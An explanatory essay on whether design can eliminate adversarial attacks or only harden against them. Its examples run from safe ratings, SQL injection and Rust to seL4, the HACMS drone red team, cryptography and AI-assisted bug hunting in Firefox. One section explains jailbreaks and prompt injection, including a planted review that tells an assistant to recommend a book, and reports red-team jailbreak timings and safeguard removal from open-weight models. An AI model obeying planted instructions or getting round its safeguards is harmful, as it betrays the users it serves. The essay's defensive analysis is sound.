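# Whether adversarial attacks on complex systems can be eliminated or only reduced

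## What an adversarial attack is and what eliminating it could mean

In an adversarial attack, someone who can choose what goes into a system deliberately tries to make it fail, and can change the attempt if it does not work. The system may be a bank vault, an electricity meter, a web browser or a program that answers questions in English. People who defend such systems have long disagreed about whether good design can remove attacks altogether or only make them rarer, more expensive or less harmful. They disagree partly about facts and partly because "eliminated" can mean several things, and a system can satisfy one meaning while failing another.

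### Attacks and accidents

The same flaw can cause accidents or allow attacks, but at very different rates. Suppose one input in a billion makes a program fail, and the program receives ten million ordinary inputs a day. It will fail by chance about once every hundred days. An attacker who searches for that input and finds it can cause the failure at will, on whichever day it does the most damage.

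*Programming Satan's Computer*, by Anderson and Needham, compares security work to programming a machine whose answers are "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment". Ordinary engineers have to deal only with Murphy's computer, where whatever can go wrong will. Schneier (2001) writes in his *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson* that reliable software has to survive random errors, while secure software has to survive an intelligent opponent who keeps trying.

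Anderson and Needham describe a prepaid electricity meter system that shows how a deliberate attack differs from a random error. Customers bought tokens in a shop for their meters at home. The designers protected the amount of credit on each token but not the tariff code, which set the price per unit. A random error in that code would have been rare and might as easily have raised the price as lowered it. An attacker could set the price to a fraction of a cent per kilowatt hour, and the meter would then run almost forever.

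An adaptive attacker knows the defence and changes the attack to get around it. A defence that stops old attacks may do nothing against one, so a test that only replays old attacks is weak evidence that the defence works.

### Language models and their safeguards

A language model, the kind of program that chatbots run on, produces text piece by piece, each time choosing a likely continuation of the text so far. Developers train the model on an enormous amount of text and then on examples of the answers they want, rather than writing rules for its behaviour. The results of training are stored in billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, which nobody can read the way a programmer reads code.

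A safeguard is any measure meant to stop people misusing an AI system. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, describes the common ones. Developers train the model to refuse certain requests. They add filters, often smaller models, that check inputs or outputs and can block a harmful answer before the user sees it. They also monitor accounts and ban people who seem to be misusing the system.

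A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards are meant to block. A universal jailbreak is one method that works across a wide range of blocked requests. In prompt injection, somebody hides instructions in material the system reads, such as a web page, and the system follows them against its user's wishes. The US standards agency NIST (2025) calls this "indirect" prompt injection, and uses "direct" for when the user types the overriding instructions.

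Suppose a bookshop's AI assistant must never reveal the ending of a detective novel. A customer who words a message so that the assistant reveals it anyway has found a jailbreak. If the same wording works for nearly every novel in the shop, with only the title changed, the jailbreak is universal. A stranger might also plant a line in an online review telling any assistant that reads it to recommend a particular book. If the shop's assistant reads the review on a customer's behalf and obeys, that is prompt injection, and the customer is the victim rather than the attacker.

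### Four claims a defender can make

| Claim | What the defender asserts | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Complete elimination | No successful attack exists at all. | Any successful attack |
| Class elimination | The system's design makes one defined kind of attack impossible. | A successful attack of that kind |
| Bounded guarantee | A proof shows that no attack within a stated limit succeeds. Beyond the limit the defender promises nothing. | A successful attack within the limit, which would expose an error in the proof or a false assumption |
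| Hardening | Attacks remain, but they are rarer, costlier or less harmful than before. | Evidence that they are no rarer, costlier or less harmful |

The logic is easier to see in symbols. Let X be the set of everything an attacker could submit to a system S, and let F be the set of outcomes that count as failure. Complete elimination is then the statement

for all x in X, S(x) is not in F.

A single x that produces a failure makes this claim false, however many other inputs the system handles correctly. Class elimination and the bounded guarantee each cover every x in a smaller set. Class elimination covers all x of a certain kind, and the bounded guarantee covers all x that require no more than b of the attacker's resources. A successful attack outside the smaller set does not refute either claim. Hardening claims concern quantities, such as the minimum resources a successful attack requires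 or the attack success rate (the share of attempts that get through), so one successful attack does not refute them. A defender who claims only hardening admits that some risk, called residual risk, remains after the defences are in place.

One failure, then, is enough to refute a claim of complete elimination. *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley, 2016) argues that even a long record without failures cannot prove such a claim, because security is a statement about the future and nobody can observe that something will never happen. Herley used a password of six lowercase letters at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident. Those years don't show whether the password was good enough or nobody tried to guess it. They do confirm the smaller claim that nobody would break in during that period, which can be tested because it has a time limit.

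A search can still prove a "for all" statement if the searcher can try everything. Blaze (2004) calculated in *Safecracking for the computer scientist* that a common type of three-number safe lock, with a million nominal combinations, may have only 51,200 that differ mechanically. A motorised dialler can work through the combinations of most such locks overnight or over a weekend. Trying every input to a language model is not feasible, because a message of just 100 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads) from a vocabulary of 50,000 can take about 10⁴⁷⁰ forms.

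That leaves proof, which can cover infinitely many inputs at once. But a proof has to start from assumptions about what the attacker can and cannot do, as Herley points out, and an attacker may violate them. Böhme (2024) argues in *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening* that, in general, we must assume any sufficiently large software system has exploitable flaws. He supports this with nine kinds of blind spot and cases in which attackers used them. This is a strong reason to doubt that attacks on large programs can be eliminated, but it doesn't prove that they can't. His claim also faces the reverse of Herley's problem, because even if a large system goes unbroken for decades, a pessimist can reply that nobody has found the flaw yet.

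### A vault rated in minutes

Safe makers have long made more modest claims. Blaze writes that no safe is impenetrable; safes differ in how long they take to open, what tools are needed and what evidence is left. The best ratings from UL, an American testing organisation, are for 15, 30 and 60 minutes. Each rating also specifies the kind of attack. UL (2009) lists classes from TL-15, for resistance to tools at the door and front face, up to TXTL-60X6, for resistance to tools, torches and explosives at the door and body. A single cabinet can also need different resistance times for different attacks. The US rule on storing controlled drugs, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Physical security controls for non-practitioners*, requires 30 man-minutes against surreptitious entry (the kind that leaves no trace), 10 man-minutes against forced entry and 20 man-hours against manipulation of the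 lock.

A bank vault illustrates two of the four claims. Complete elimination is false, because a thief with a good cutting torch and enough time will get in. Class elimination may well be true for some kinds of attack. If the door has a combination dial and no keyhole, nobody can pick the lock or open it with a stolen key, though thieves will try other ways in.

A bounded guarantee is possible against guessing. If the manager picks one of N combinations at random, and the thief learns from a wrong try only that it was wrong, then k different tries succeed with probability k/N. With 51,200 combinations, 512 tries give the thief a 1% chance, and no guessing strategy does better. This limit on the probability is proven, but the proof assumes that the thief learns nothing else from a wrong try, which is false for many locks. Blaze explains that a practised person can feel or read small imperfections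 in the mechanism at the dial and use them to find the combination without trying every one.

The minutes on a safe's label are an estimate, not a guarantee that it will resist attack for that long. Testers attack a sample with the best equipment on the market, under better conditions than a burglar would have, and their figure holds only as long as nobody invents a better tool. The rating can also be too low. Blaze notes that a government container rated at zero minutes against force may still take an hour or more to open in the field.

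The bank mostly buys hardening. A door that holds for 30 minutes is very useful if the alarm brings guards in 15, and keeping less cash in the vault overnight limits the loss when they arrive late.

So a locksmith who says that anyone can get into any vault and a manager who says that this vault is secure need not be contradicting each other. The same is often true of arguments about AI. The UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested, which shows that attacks on those systems had not been completely eliminated. It also compared two leading models released six months apart. Its expert red team (people employed to attack a system in order to test it) took 10 minutes to get the first model to answer requests for help with biological misuse, and over 7 hours for the second. That is evidence of hardening, measured by how long an attack takes, as it is for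 safes. A critic who quotes the first finding and a developer who quotes the second will both be right. A demand for a "jailbreak-proof" model, such as one a government made in June 2026, is on its plain reading a demand for complete elimination.

Some recent standards require much less. The *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, sets a minimum that requires developers to deploy reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards against a designated set of readily accessible jailbreaks. Several leading models did not meet this minimum in August 2026. Meeting it would not establish whether a model resists jailbreaks outside the set.

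### The threat model comes first

In *Attack Trees*, Schneier (1999) wanted people to ask "Secure from whom?" and "Secure for how long?" before calling anything secure. The answers make up a threat model, a statement of who the attacker is, what they want, what access they have and what they can spend.

Schneier's attack tree uses the answers to calculate the cost of an attack. The attacker's goal, such as opening a safe, is at the top of the tree, and the ways of reaching it are below. The cost is that of the cheapest route when the attacker can choose between routes, and the sum of the steps when every step is needed. In his invented example, the cheapest route without special equipment is to bribe the person who knows the combination, for $20,000. If the owner raises that person's pay until a bribe would cost $80,000, the cheapest attack costs $60,000, presumably the price of hiring thugs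 to make threats. Quadrupling the cost of bribery only triples the cost of opening the safe, because an adaptive attacker changes route. Whether $60,000 is enough to protect the safe depends on what is in it and who wants it.

Proofs of security need the same care, because they cover only the attacks within their mathematical models. When NIST was choosing a new encryption standard in the late 1990s, the designers of one candidate, DFC, proved that part of their cipher defeated certain attacks. Other cryptographers then attacked reduced versions of the cipher with methods outside the proof's model. The proof was still valid, but the designers conceded, according to NIST's *Status Report on the First Round*, that provable security "is not a panacea outside its domain of applicability".

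Whether attacks on a language model can be eliminated often depends on what access the attacker has. NIST distinguishes attackers who can only send queries, attackers who control documents the model will read, and attackers who can change the model itself. Anyone can download, run and alter the parameters of an open-weight model, so everyone belongs to the last group. They can switch off the filters, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that they can also disable the built-in safeguards by retraining the model on harmful examples. The developer cannot recall the copies to repair them. A security claim can therefore be true of a model on a company's own servers but false of the same model once it is downloaded. For its open-weight gpt-oss models, OpenAI reported that versions deliberately retrained for harm did not reach its thresholds for high capability. OpenAI thus accepted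 that the attack works and claimed a limit on what the attacker gains.

The threat model also has to be fixed in advance. Otherwise a defender could protect the claim from any evidence by ruling successful attacks out of scope, and a critic could defeat any defence by adding bribery or explosives. The list of failures has to be settled too, and it is easy to leave something off. Böhme gives the example of a Google tool for cropping pictures on Android phones, released in 2018, for which nobody had written down that cropping must delete the removed part. Five years later, researchers found that this part was still in the file, so someone who had cropped a card number out of a photograph might have sent it anyway.

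### Safe and still useful

Eliminating attacks completely is trivial if the system doesn't have to be useful. A language model that refuses every message, for example, can't be jailbroken. Every serious claim of elimination therefore implies that the system also still does its job. Böhme writes that every defence has to draw a line between what an attacker must never be able to do and what a user must always be able to do.

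Users need access only when they have a proper use for it, which may be a long way off. *Defining Information Security* offers two counterexamples to the idea that they must always have access, the time-lock and the seed vault on Svalbard, which protect their contents by keeping everyone out. Both still provide access when it is needed, since the time-lock opens in the morning and the seeds are there for use after a catastrophe.

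For a language model, the two halves can conflict within a single message. Two customers of the bookshop might ask how a novel ends in exactly the same words, one because she has finished it and wants to talk about the murderer, the other before opening it. A filter that checks only the words must either spoil the book for the second customer or block the first customer's harmless request, which is called a false refusal. How often this conflict arises depends on the subject. The UK AI Security Institute suggests that categories of misuse with few innocent applications may be easier to defend without losing beneficial uses. It also often found jailbreaks much more easily outside biological misuse, which is one of the most heavily defended areas.

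## Kinds of attack that design has removed

The best evidence that design can eliminate a kind of attack comes from systems that don't have to judge whether a message is hostile. Their designers claim to have made one kind of damage impossible, whatever anyone sends, and at least one of these claims has held for more than fifteen years.

### SQL injection

Most websites keep their records in databases and fetch them with commands in a language called SQL. Suppose a bank's website looks up a balance by the name a customer types, and the programmer has simply pasted the typed name into the command. When Smith types her name, the database receives:

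`SELECT account_balance FROM user_data WHERE user_name = 'Smith'`

If an attacker types `x' OR 'a'='a` into the same box, the quotation mark after the x ends the name early and the rest becomes part of the command:

`SELECT account_balance FROM user_data WHERE user_name = 'x' OR 'a'='a'`

The letter a always equals itself, so the condition is true for every customer and the database returns every balance. This attack, called SQL injection, works because the programmer's command and the attacker's text reach the database as one string, with nothing to mark where one stops and the other starts.

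A parameterised query, or prepared statement, sends the two separately. GitHub's *Thinking beyond SQL injection* (2022) gives this version of the command:

`SELECT account_balance FROM user_data WHERE user_name = ?`

The program sends this template first, with a question mark where the name will go. The database analyses it and fixes the command's structure, which is to read one column of one table and keep the rows where the name matches a value still to come. The program supplies the value only after that. Cloudflare's *How to prevent SQL injection* describes the same order, in which the programmer defines the acceptable SQL and then sets the parameters. The attacker's text arrives too late to alter the command, so the database looks for a customer whose name is literally `x' OR 'a'='a`, finds none and returns nothing.

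A program can build a database command from a template q and text v that a user types. If it pastes v into q, the database analyses the combined string, so whoever chooses v can change the structure of the command. If it uses a parameterised query instead, the database analyses only q, and the structure is the same for every v, so nobody has to test every possible v or anticipate what an attacker might type.

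An older defence rejects input that contains suspicious characters. This only hardens the system, because it depends on the programmer's list of characters being complete. It also rejects legitimate input, such as the name O'Brien if apostrophes are banned. A parameterised query treats all input as data, so it finds O'Brien's balance and blocks the attack without having to tell the two apart.

GitHub notes that some parts of a query can't be parameterised. One example is the name of the column to sort by. As a remedy, MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, describes an allow-list, which lets the user pick only from options the programmer wrote in advance.

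### Buffer overflows

A buffer is a stretch of memory that a program sets aside, such as 16 characters for a name. C and C++, the languages behind most operating systems, let a faulty program write a 17th character, which overwrites whatever lies next to the buffer. Sometimes that is the address of the next instruction, and an attacker who chooses the extra characters can then take over the machine. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes how the researchers Tadayoshi Kohno and Stefan Savage encoded a song that played normally on a PC but overflowed a buffer in a car's CD player, which let them run their own code.

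Memory-safe languages prevent buffer overflows. In Rust, for example, a program that tries to write to position 17 of a 16-character buffer fails a check and stops. Rust's compiler, which turns source code into a runnable program, also rejects code that might use a piece of memory after releasing it. An attacker may still be able to crash the program by triggering a check, but can't use the overflow to seize control.

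Google has tried this on a very large scale in Android. The number of memory-safety vulnerabilities fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 by the time of a 2024 Google report, according to The Hacker News (2025). Vander Stoep (2025) reports in *Rust in Android* that their share of all Android vulnerabilities was above 70% in 2019 and fell below 20% for the first time in 2025. Because the count fell too, the falling share can't be explained only by an increase in other flaws. Google achieved this mainly by changing the language of new code, and much of the old C and C++ is still there.

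Vander Stoep also reports that Google had found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in Android's roughly 5 million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million lines. The historical rate for Android's C and C++ code was about 1,000 per million. A rate based on a single flaw is uncertain, and people have had longer to find the flaws in the older code. But even if Google had missed nine more in the Rust code, the rate would be 2 per million, still 500 times lower than for C and C++.

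The one flaw was a buffer overflow in a component that handles images. Rust lets programmers mark a block of code as "unsafe" and do some of the checks themselves, which is sometimes necessary to work with hardware or older code. About 4% of Android's Rust is in such blocks, and the overflow was in one of them. Google fixed it before release, and a separate defence, which puts forbidden zones around blocks of memory, would have turned any attack into a crash. So the claim that Rust eliminates this class of attack strictly applies only to the other 96%, provided that the unsafe blocks and the compiler are correct. The change has greatly hardened Android as a whole, but has not eliminated the class from it.

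Using Rust doesn't seem to have made the engineers' work harder. Rust changes spent about 25% less time in review than C++ changes, and Google had to withdraw medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often.

### A proof about an operating system

Memory safety removes one class of programming error. Formal verification can go further by proving mathematically that a program does exactly what its specification requires. The best-known example is the microkernel seL4. A kernel is the part of an operating system that has unlimited access to the hardware, so a flaw there can undermine everything else. A microkernel is a kernel designed to be as small as possible.

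Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, wrote an abstract specification of what the kernel should do in response to any request, and a more detailed one that includes its data structures and algorithms. They then proved that the C program refines the detailed specification and that the detailed specification refines the abstract one. A program refines a specification if it can do only what the specification allows. The proof works by matching states. The team had to show that whenever the program can move from a state s to s′, and the specification is in a state σ that matches s, the specification allows a move from σ to some σ′ that matches s′. If the two match at the start and every step preserves the match, they will always match.

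The proof places no restriction on what other programs on the machine do, "be they benign, buggy, or malicious". If its assumptions hold, nothing those programs do can crash the kernel, trap it in an endless loop or overflow one of its buffers.

The seL4 kernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly code. The proof covered 7,500 of the lines of C and was 200,000 lines long. Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years and the proof about 20, although 9 of those went into tools and methods that others could reuse. Student projects and work on a second version had found 16 defects in the C code before its verification began in earnest, and verification found another 144. Most of the 144 were typing mistakes and misreadings, but many could have crashed the kernel or created a security hole.

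The guarantee depends on assumptions that the seL4 project lists in *What the Proofs Assume*. The hardware must work as the model predicts and must not have been tampered with. The assembly code and the code that starts the kernel must be correct. Devices that can write to memory directly must not misbehave. In 2009 the team also had to assume that the compiler was correct. Klein, Andronick and colleagues, in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, extended the proof to the binary code that the processor runs, so some types of processor no longer need that assumption. They also proved that the kernel stops secrets from leaking between programs, but only through channels that the model includes. The model leaves out timing, so the time an operation takes might still reveal something.

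The specification may also be wrong. Klein and colleagues concede that a cynic could call their result a proof that the program has precisely the same bugs as the specification. They answer that the specification is a third of the size of the program and much easier to reason about, and that whole classes of bug can't occur in it.

The record since then supports them. The seL4 project reports that nobody has found a functional-correctness defect in the kernel's verified code since 2009. People have found defects in every kind of unverified code in the kernel, including the start-up code. Outside testers saw the same pattern in CompCert, a C compiler with a correctness proof. Fisher and colleagues report that John Regehr's team tested C compilers with randomly generated programs and found 325 bugs. The few bugs in CompCert were in a part that the proof did not cover and in its model of the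 hardware. The team found none in the verified middle section after six years of processor time, though every other compiler had bugs there.

### Attacking a verified helicopter

Random tests, however, don't show how a system withstands intelligent opponents. The American defence research agency DARPA provided such opponents in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS), which began in 2012 and applied formal methods to drones, a helicopter and ground vehicles. Fisher and colleagues, writing as its managers, describe a threat model in which the attackers know everything about the system, including its source code, but can't touch it physically, and the hardware works correctly.

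A professional red team first had six weeks with each unmodified vehicle, its documentation and its source code, and found serious vulnerabilities in all of them. It could take control of a quadcopter in mid-flight and crash its operator's computer. Researchers then rewrote much of the quadcopter's software in a restricted language that guarantees memory safety, and proved that it would discard any message that was malformed or from an unauthorised sender. The red team had another six weeks with the new code and failed to break in by radio.

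For the next, harder test, the researchers gave the drone a second computer to handle communication and flight plans while the first kept the drone stable. They used seL4 to divide the second computer into two partitions. One contained the verified code that security depended on, including everything that handled messages from the ground, and the other contained an ordinary Linux system running a camera application. Boeing's engineers set up an unmanned helicopter, the Little Bird, in a similar way. This time the red team started with full administrator control of the Linux partition. After six weeks it had neither escaped the partition nor disrupted either aircraft. In one test it destroyed the camera application during a flight, but the drone kept flying.

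Two facts strengthen the otherwise modest evidence of six weeks without a break-in. Red teams with the same access and time had broken into the unprotected versions, and the seL4 proof implied that the partition would hold.

The managers' account leaves out some of what the red team found. In its final report, Draper Laboratory's *The Fracture Project* (2017), the red team credits the programme with "an unprecedented level of security against many important classes of attack" but adds that vulnerabilities remained at the end. Some came from specifications that did not match what people wanted. One aircraft could leave the area its software was supposed to keep it in, and an attacker could make a ground vehicle hit obstacles because the designers had modelled its braking badly. Others were in the communications, much of which the programme had ruled out of scope. Non-experts had also misused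 the verification tools and believed they had guarantees that they did not. None of these findings refutes the proofs, but a vehicle can still crash if its specification is wrong.

### Guarantees that rest on hard problems

Cryptography offers another sort of guarantee. The one-time pad, for example, keeps a message secret however much computing power or mathematical skill the attacker has. The sender and receiver share a secret random key as long as the message and use it only once. Each letter of the key sets how far to shift the matching letter of the message through the alphabet, with A for no places, B for one and so on. If an eavesdropper intercepts QXB, the message could be YES, with the key STJ, or NAY, with the key DXD. Every three-letter message has exactly one key that turns it into QXB, and all 17,576 keys are equally likely, so the intercepted text doesn't help the eavesdropper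 work out which message was sent.

In general, if m is a message of n letters and c is a ciphertext of the same length, then

P(c | m) = 1/26ⁿ

for every m. The probability doesn't depend on the message, so seeing c tells the eavesdropper nothing except the length. Claude Shannon published the proof in 1949. It covers only reading, since someone who can intercept the message can still change letters in it. It also requires the two sides to exchange, safely and in advance, as much key as they will ever have text, which is impractical for most uses.

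Ciphers in everyday use have short keys instead, and their guarantees are conditional. Public-key encryption, for example, lets strangers communicate securely without first sharing a secret. A typical theorem about it has the form "if problem P is too hard to solve in practice, this cipher is too hard to break". Mathematicians prove it by showing how to turn any method of breaking the cipher into a method of solving P. They haven't proved that P is hard, but they believe it is because many capable people have tried and failed to solve it. Herley warned about this kind of evidence, in which a system is trusted because no attack on it is known to have succeeded. Some important ciphers have no such theorem, and this is the only evidence that they are secure.

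In December 2026 the condition failed for some of the cryptography in use. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at both companies, while testing unreleased AI models, had independently discovered flaws in cryptography that internet users rely on. The flaws are in the mathematics itself and, according to the companies, "have always existed". The companies named no algorithm, gave no methods and described the findings as no immediate threat to the public. Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that US agencies had said much the same three days earlier about discoveries that AI companies had disclosed to them, and that the National Security Agency had urged the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to newer encryption. Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic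 research* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre called the discovery new and valid.

Any theorem of the form "if P is hard, the cipher is secure" is still true after someone finds an easier way to solve P, but it no longer protects anyone who relies on P being hard. Outsiders can't judge how much protection people have lost without knowing the algorithms or the resources an attack requires, since a weakness can make a cipher easier to break but still far too hard for any attacker. But the weaknesses existed all the years the ciphers seemed sound, and nobody could have discovered them by watching the ciphers work.

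The remedy is to change the assumption. "Post-quantum" standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, rest on different mathematics, and the companies say the new standards don't share these weaknesses. Both plan to move their own systems to them by the first half of 2027. But newer assumptions can fail too. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme, although it affected no production system. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted that month by Willison (2026), thought the timing was fortunate because the world is already changing its ciphers. He thought AI that is good at breaking ciphers could increase confidence in the mathematical problems that survive, unless it undermines all of them.

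The guarantees of seL4 and public-key encryption are both conditional. Engineers can test the chip and review the few hundred lines of assembly code that seL4's guarantee depends on. Public-key encryption depends on a mathematical problem being hard to solve, and confirming that would require ruling out every method that anyone might ever discover.

### What the successes have in common

Each success began with a precise statement of what must never happen. A machine can enforce "no typed text changes the structure of the command" or "no write lands outside the buffer", or a mathematician can prove it. The specifications that failed in HACMS were about braking and staying within an area, which required the software's model to match the physical world.

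The systems also have a boundary that they can enforce without having to interpret what crosses it. A database keeps the command and the value separate whatever the value means, and seL4 keeps two programs separate whatever they do. A language model takes in its instructions and the material it works on as a single stream of text, with no such boundary between them.

Finally, the part that everyone has to trust is small. For seL4, some 200,000 lines of proof covered 7,500 lines of program. At that rate, a million-line program would need more than 26 million lines of proof. Fisher and colleagues think it unlikely that anyone will ever verify all software so thoroughly, and advise against trying. The drone's designers verified the software around the camera application and Linux, but not those two programs themselves, so that an attacker who controlled both still couldn't reach the flight controls.

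### Attackers who go elsewhere

Sceptics reply that attackers will simply switch to the next cheapest route, as in Schneier's attack tree. Fisher and colleagues acknowledge that their methods deal only with errors in writing the software. They list other ways in, including weak passwords, dishonest users, faulty hardware and side channels (information that leaks through things such as timing and power use). A perfect database query doesn't stop a thief who logs in with an administrator's stolen password.

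Old and careless code also lets attackers in. TechTarget's *How to prevent SQL injection with prepared statements* calls SQL injection fairly easy to prevent, yet it regularly appears among the ten most critical web risks listed by OWASP, a foundation that works on software security. Invicti, a company that sells security testing, points to an SQL injection flaw in PostgreSQL, a widely used database system, that helped attackers break into remote-support software, affecting the US Treasury among others. Parameterised queries have eliminated the attack from programs that use them properly, but it persists elsewhere, and a programmer can reintroduce it by pasting a single string into a query.

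Even with these limits, eliminating a class of attack differs from hardening a system against it. Defenders have to keep updating a filter as attackers learn to get round it, whereas a parameterised query written years ago still resists every input, including any that an attacker or an AI system may think of next year. A removed class stays removed for as long as the assumptions hold and nobody puts the fault back. The December announcement is a warning about those assumptions, especially those about what nobody has yet discovered.

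Removing one class of attack can also strengthen the defences against others. Vander Stoep points out that attackers chain memory flaws together to get past other protections, so making such flaws rare improves the whole system. The benefit also depends on which attacks remain. HACMS concentrated on remote attacks because one person can launch them against many vehicles at once over a wide area. An attacker who needs physical access to each helicopter is still dangerous, but needs far more people and time to do the same damage.

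## Whether finding and fixing flaws can exhaust them

Removing a whole class of flaw often means rewriting code, and much of the world's software is too large and too old for that. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, was an early user of the memory-safe language Rust but can't halt other work to rewrite decades of C++. Its alternative is to find and fix flaws one at a time. In April 2026, Mozilla announced that this approach could eliminate every flaw, which, by its own account, people who worked on such software had long accepted they would never do.

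### Mozilla's argument

A zero-day is a flaw that nobody has released a fix for yet. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* describes how its engineers searched Firefox with AI models from Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.6 led to 22 security fixes in version 148, and an early version of a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, led to 271 in version 150. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports 423 security fixes in April, compared with roughly 420 over the previous 14 months.

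Mozilla argues that attackers used to have the advantage because the best discoveries took so much expert work. Automated tests missed many flaws that an expert could find by reading the code, and experts were scarce. An attacker could spend months of an expert's time on finding one flaw, while the defender had to find them all. With a model that reads code as well as the best experts, every discovery takes little human work. Mozilla's engineers had seen no kind of flaw that people could find and the model couldn't, and none that an elite human researcher couldn't have found. They concluded that the "defects are finite" and that defenders can "finally find them all".

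That conclusion needs four premises:

- Firefox contains a finite number of flaws.
- Fixes and new releases add fewer flaws than the searches remove.
- Defenders find the flaws that attackers would find, and find them first.
- The fixes reach users before attackers can do much damage.

### Sparse or dense

People argued about how many flaws remain in software long before AI could look for them. Spring (2023), in *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems*, quotes two well-known security writers. Dan Geer thought flaws were scarce enough that someone could corner the world market in them. Bruce Schneier thought they were "plentiful" but unevenly spread, so removing the easy ones makes software much safer. Each fix leaves attackers with noticeably fewer flaws if flaws are sparse, but if they are dense, an attacker who loses one soon finds another.

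Spring thinks software flaws are dense in almost the mathematical sense, meaning there is always another to find, just as there is always another fraction between any two fractions. He relies on Rice's theorem, which concerns properties of what a program does, such as never revealing a password. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no single procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program has it. So no tool can list all the flaws in all programs. Spring concludes that the supply of flaws is effectively unlimited, and recommends quick patching and systems that can survive a break-in.

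The theorem rules out a single method that works for every program, but it doesn't imply that any particular program has a flaw, or that nobody can prove a particular program correct. The seL4 team proved one correct, under stated assumptions. Firefox is also a single program with a finite number of lines. Infinitely many inputs may trigger the same mistake, but correcting the mistake prevents all of them from triggering it.

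Spring's definition of a vulnerability causes more trouble for Mozilla's argument. A vulnerability is whatever lets someone violate a security policy, written or unwritten, and policies differ between organisations and change over time. A server that looks up internet addresses for anybody who asks is working properly if its owner meant it to be public, but is vulnerable if the owner meant it only for staff. The number of flaws can therefore grow without any change to the code, because the owner puts the program to a new use or somebody thinks of a new kind of attack. Mozilla doubts that AI will uncover entirely new kinds, since programmers built Firefox in separate parts that people can reason about. That forecast may be right. The number of flaws is probably finite today for a fixed list of failures, but nobody can promise that the list won't change.

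### A program with 1,000 flaws

A finite stock need not run out. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws, its developers find and fix a share r of the remaining flaws each year, and its releases add a new flaws a year. If Nₜ is the number of flaws after t years, then

Nₜ₊₁ = (1 − r)Nₜ + a.

The number stops changing when the developers fix as many flaws as they add, which happens at N = a/r. Starting from 1,000, the stock after t years is

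Nₜ = a/r + (1,000 − a/r)(1 − r)ᵗ.

| Found and fixed each year | Added each year | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 800 | 328 | 107 | 0 |
| 20% | 60 | 860 | 529 | 375 | 300 |
| 20% | 200 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 80% | 60 | 260 | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| 80% | 240 | 440 | 300 | 300 | 300 |

The number of flaws falls toward zero only if the developers stop adding new ones. If they add 60 a year, the number levels off at 300, however long they keep searching. If one fix in ten also introduces a new flaw, the number levels off at 333.

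Better searching that raises the share of flaws found from 20% to 80% cuts the long-run stock from 300 to 75. But if the developers also use AI to write code, and add four times as many flaws, the stock returns to 300. Mozilla warns in a footnote that AI-written code could outgrow human understanding, and that its bugs could become more complex at least as fast as the tools for finding them improve.

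The formula treats all flaws as equally easy to find, which they aren't. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 flaws are easy to find and 100 are hard. Each year developers find and fix half of the remaining easy flaws and only 1% of the remaining hard ones, and no release adds new flaws. They fix 451 flaws in the first year and about 2 in the tenth. About 91 flaws then remain, nearly all of them hard, although anyone watching the reports would think the program had almost none. If a new tool then finds half the hard flaws in a year, the developers have about 45 to fix.

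### What happened to old programs

Eric Rescorla found very few signs of depletion in the early 2000s. For *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, he used ICAT, a US government index of vulnerabilities, to count the flaws people found in four operating systems as each one aged. There were 111 in Windows NT 4.0, 106 in Solaris 2.5.1, 51 in Red Hat Linux 7.0 and 39 in FreeBSD 4.0. His trend lines showed no significant fall for any of them. He also grouped flaws by the year they entered the software, from 1997 to 2000, and only the 1999 group clearly declined. When he pooled all the data, which he warned would exaggerate any decline, the fastest depletion he could get was a half-life of about two and a half years, and he couldn't rule out that there was no depletion at all.

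Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine*, got a different answer from better data. They studied OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers had long put security first, and used its source code history to work out when each flaw had entered. People reported 140 flaws between May 1998 and November 2005, of which 87 were in the code at the start and 53 came with later code. Reports of the old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. Using a statistical model, Ozment and Schechter estimated that people had found 67.6% of the old flaws, which would leave about 42. Progress was slow, and it took more than two and a half years to find the first half of the reported old flaws.

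In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD study to 2020 and added Firefox. They concluded that both had become more secure, though today's developers did not necessarily write safer code than their predecessors. Software in general may not have become more secure. XRDS's *Measuring the Occurrence of Security Bugs through Software Evolution* reports no overall rise or fall in security bugs across many projects, though some projects had strong trends up or down.

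A fall in reported flaws is hard to interpret because people may have stopped looking. Ozment and Schechter acknowledge that they had no measure of the number or skill of people searching. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, found that the number of people committing security fixes at Mozilla rose and fell in proportion to the number of fixes.

New AI tools showed how much earlier searchers had missed. According to eWeek's *Claude Mythos Discovers 271 Security Bugs in Firefox*, the model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, which must have been in the code for most of the years that Ozment and Schechter studied. Shi and colleagues collected 1,630 Firefox vulnerabilities from nine years, or about 180 a year. Mozilla fixed more than twice that yearly average in April 2026 alone. The two counts may be based on different definitions of a flaw, but we would expect such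 a jump if the easy flaws had been running out and many hard ones were left.

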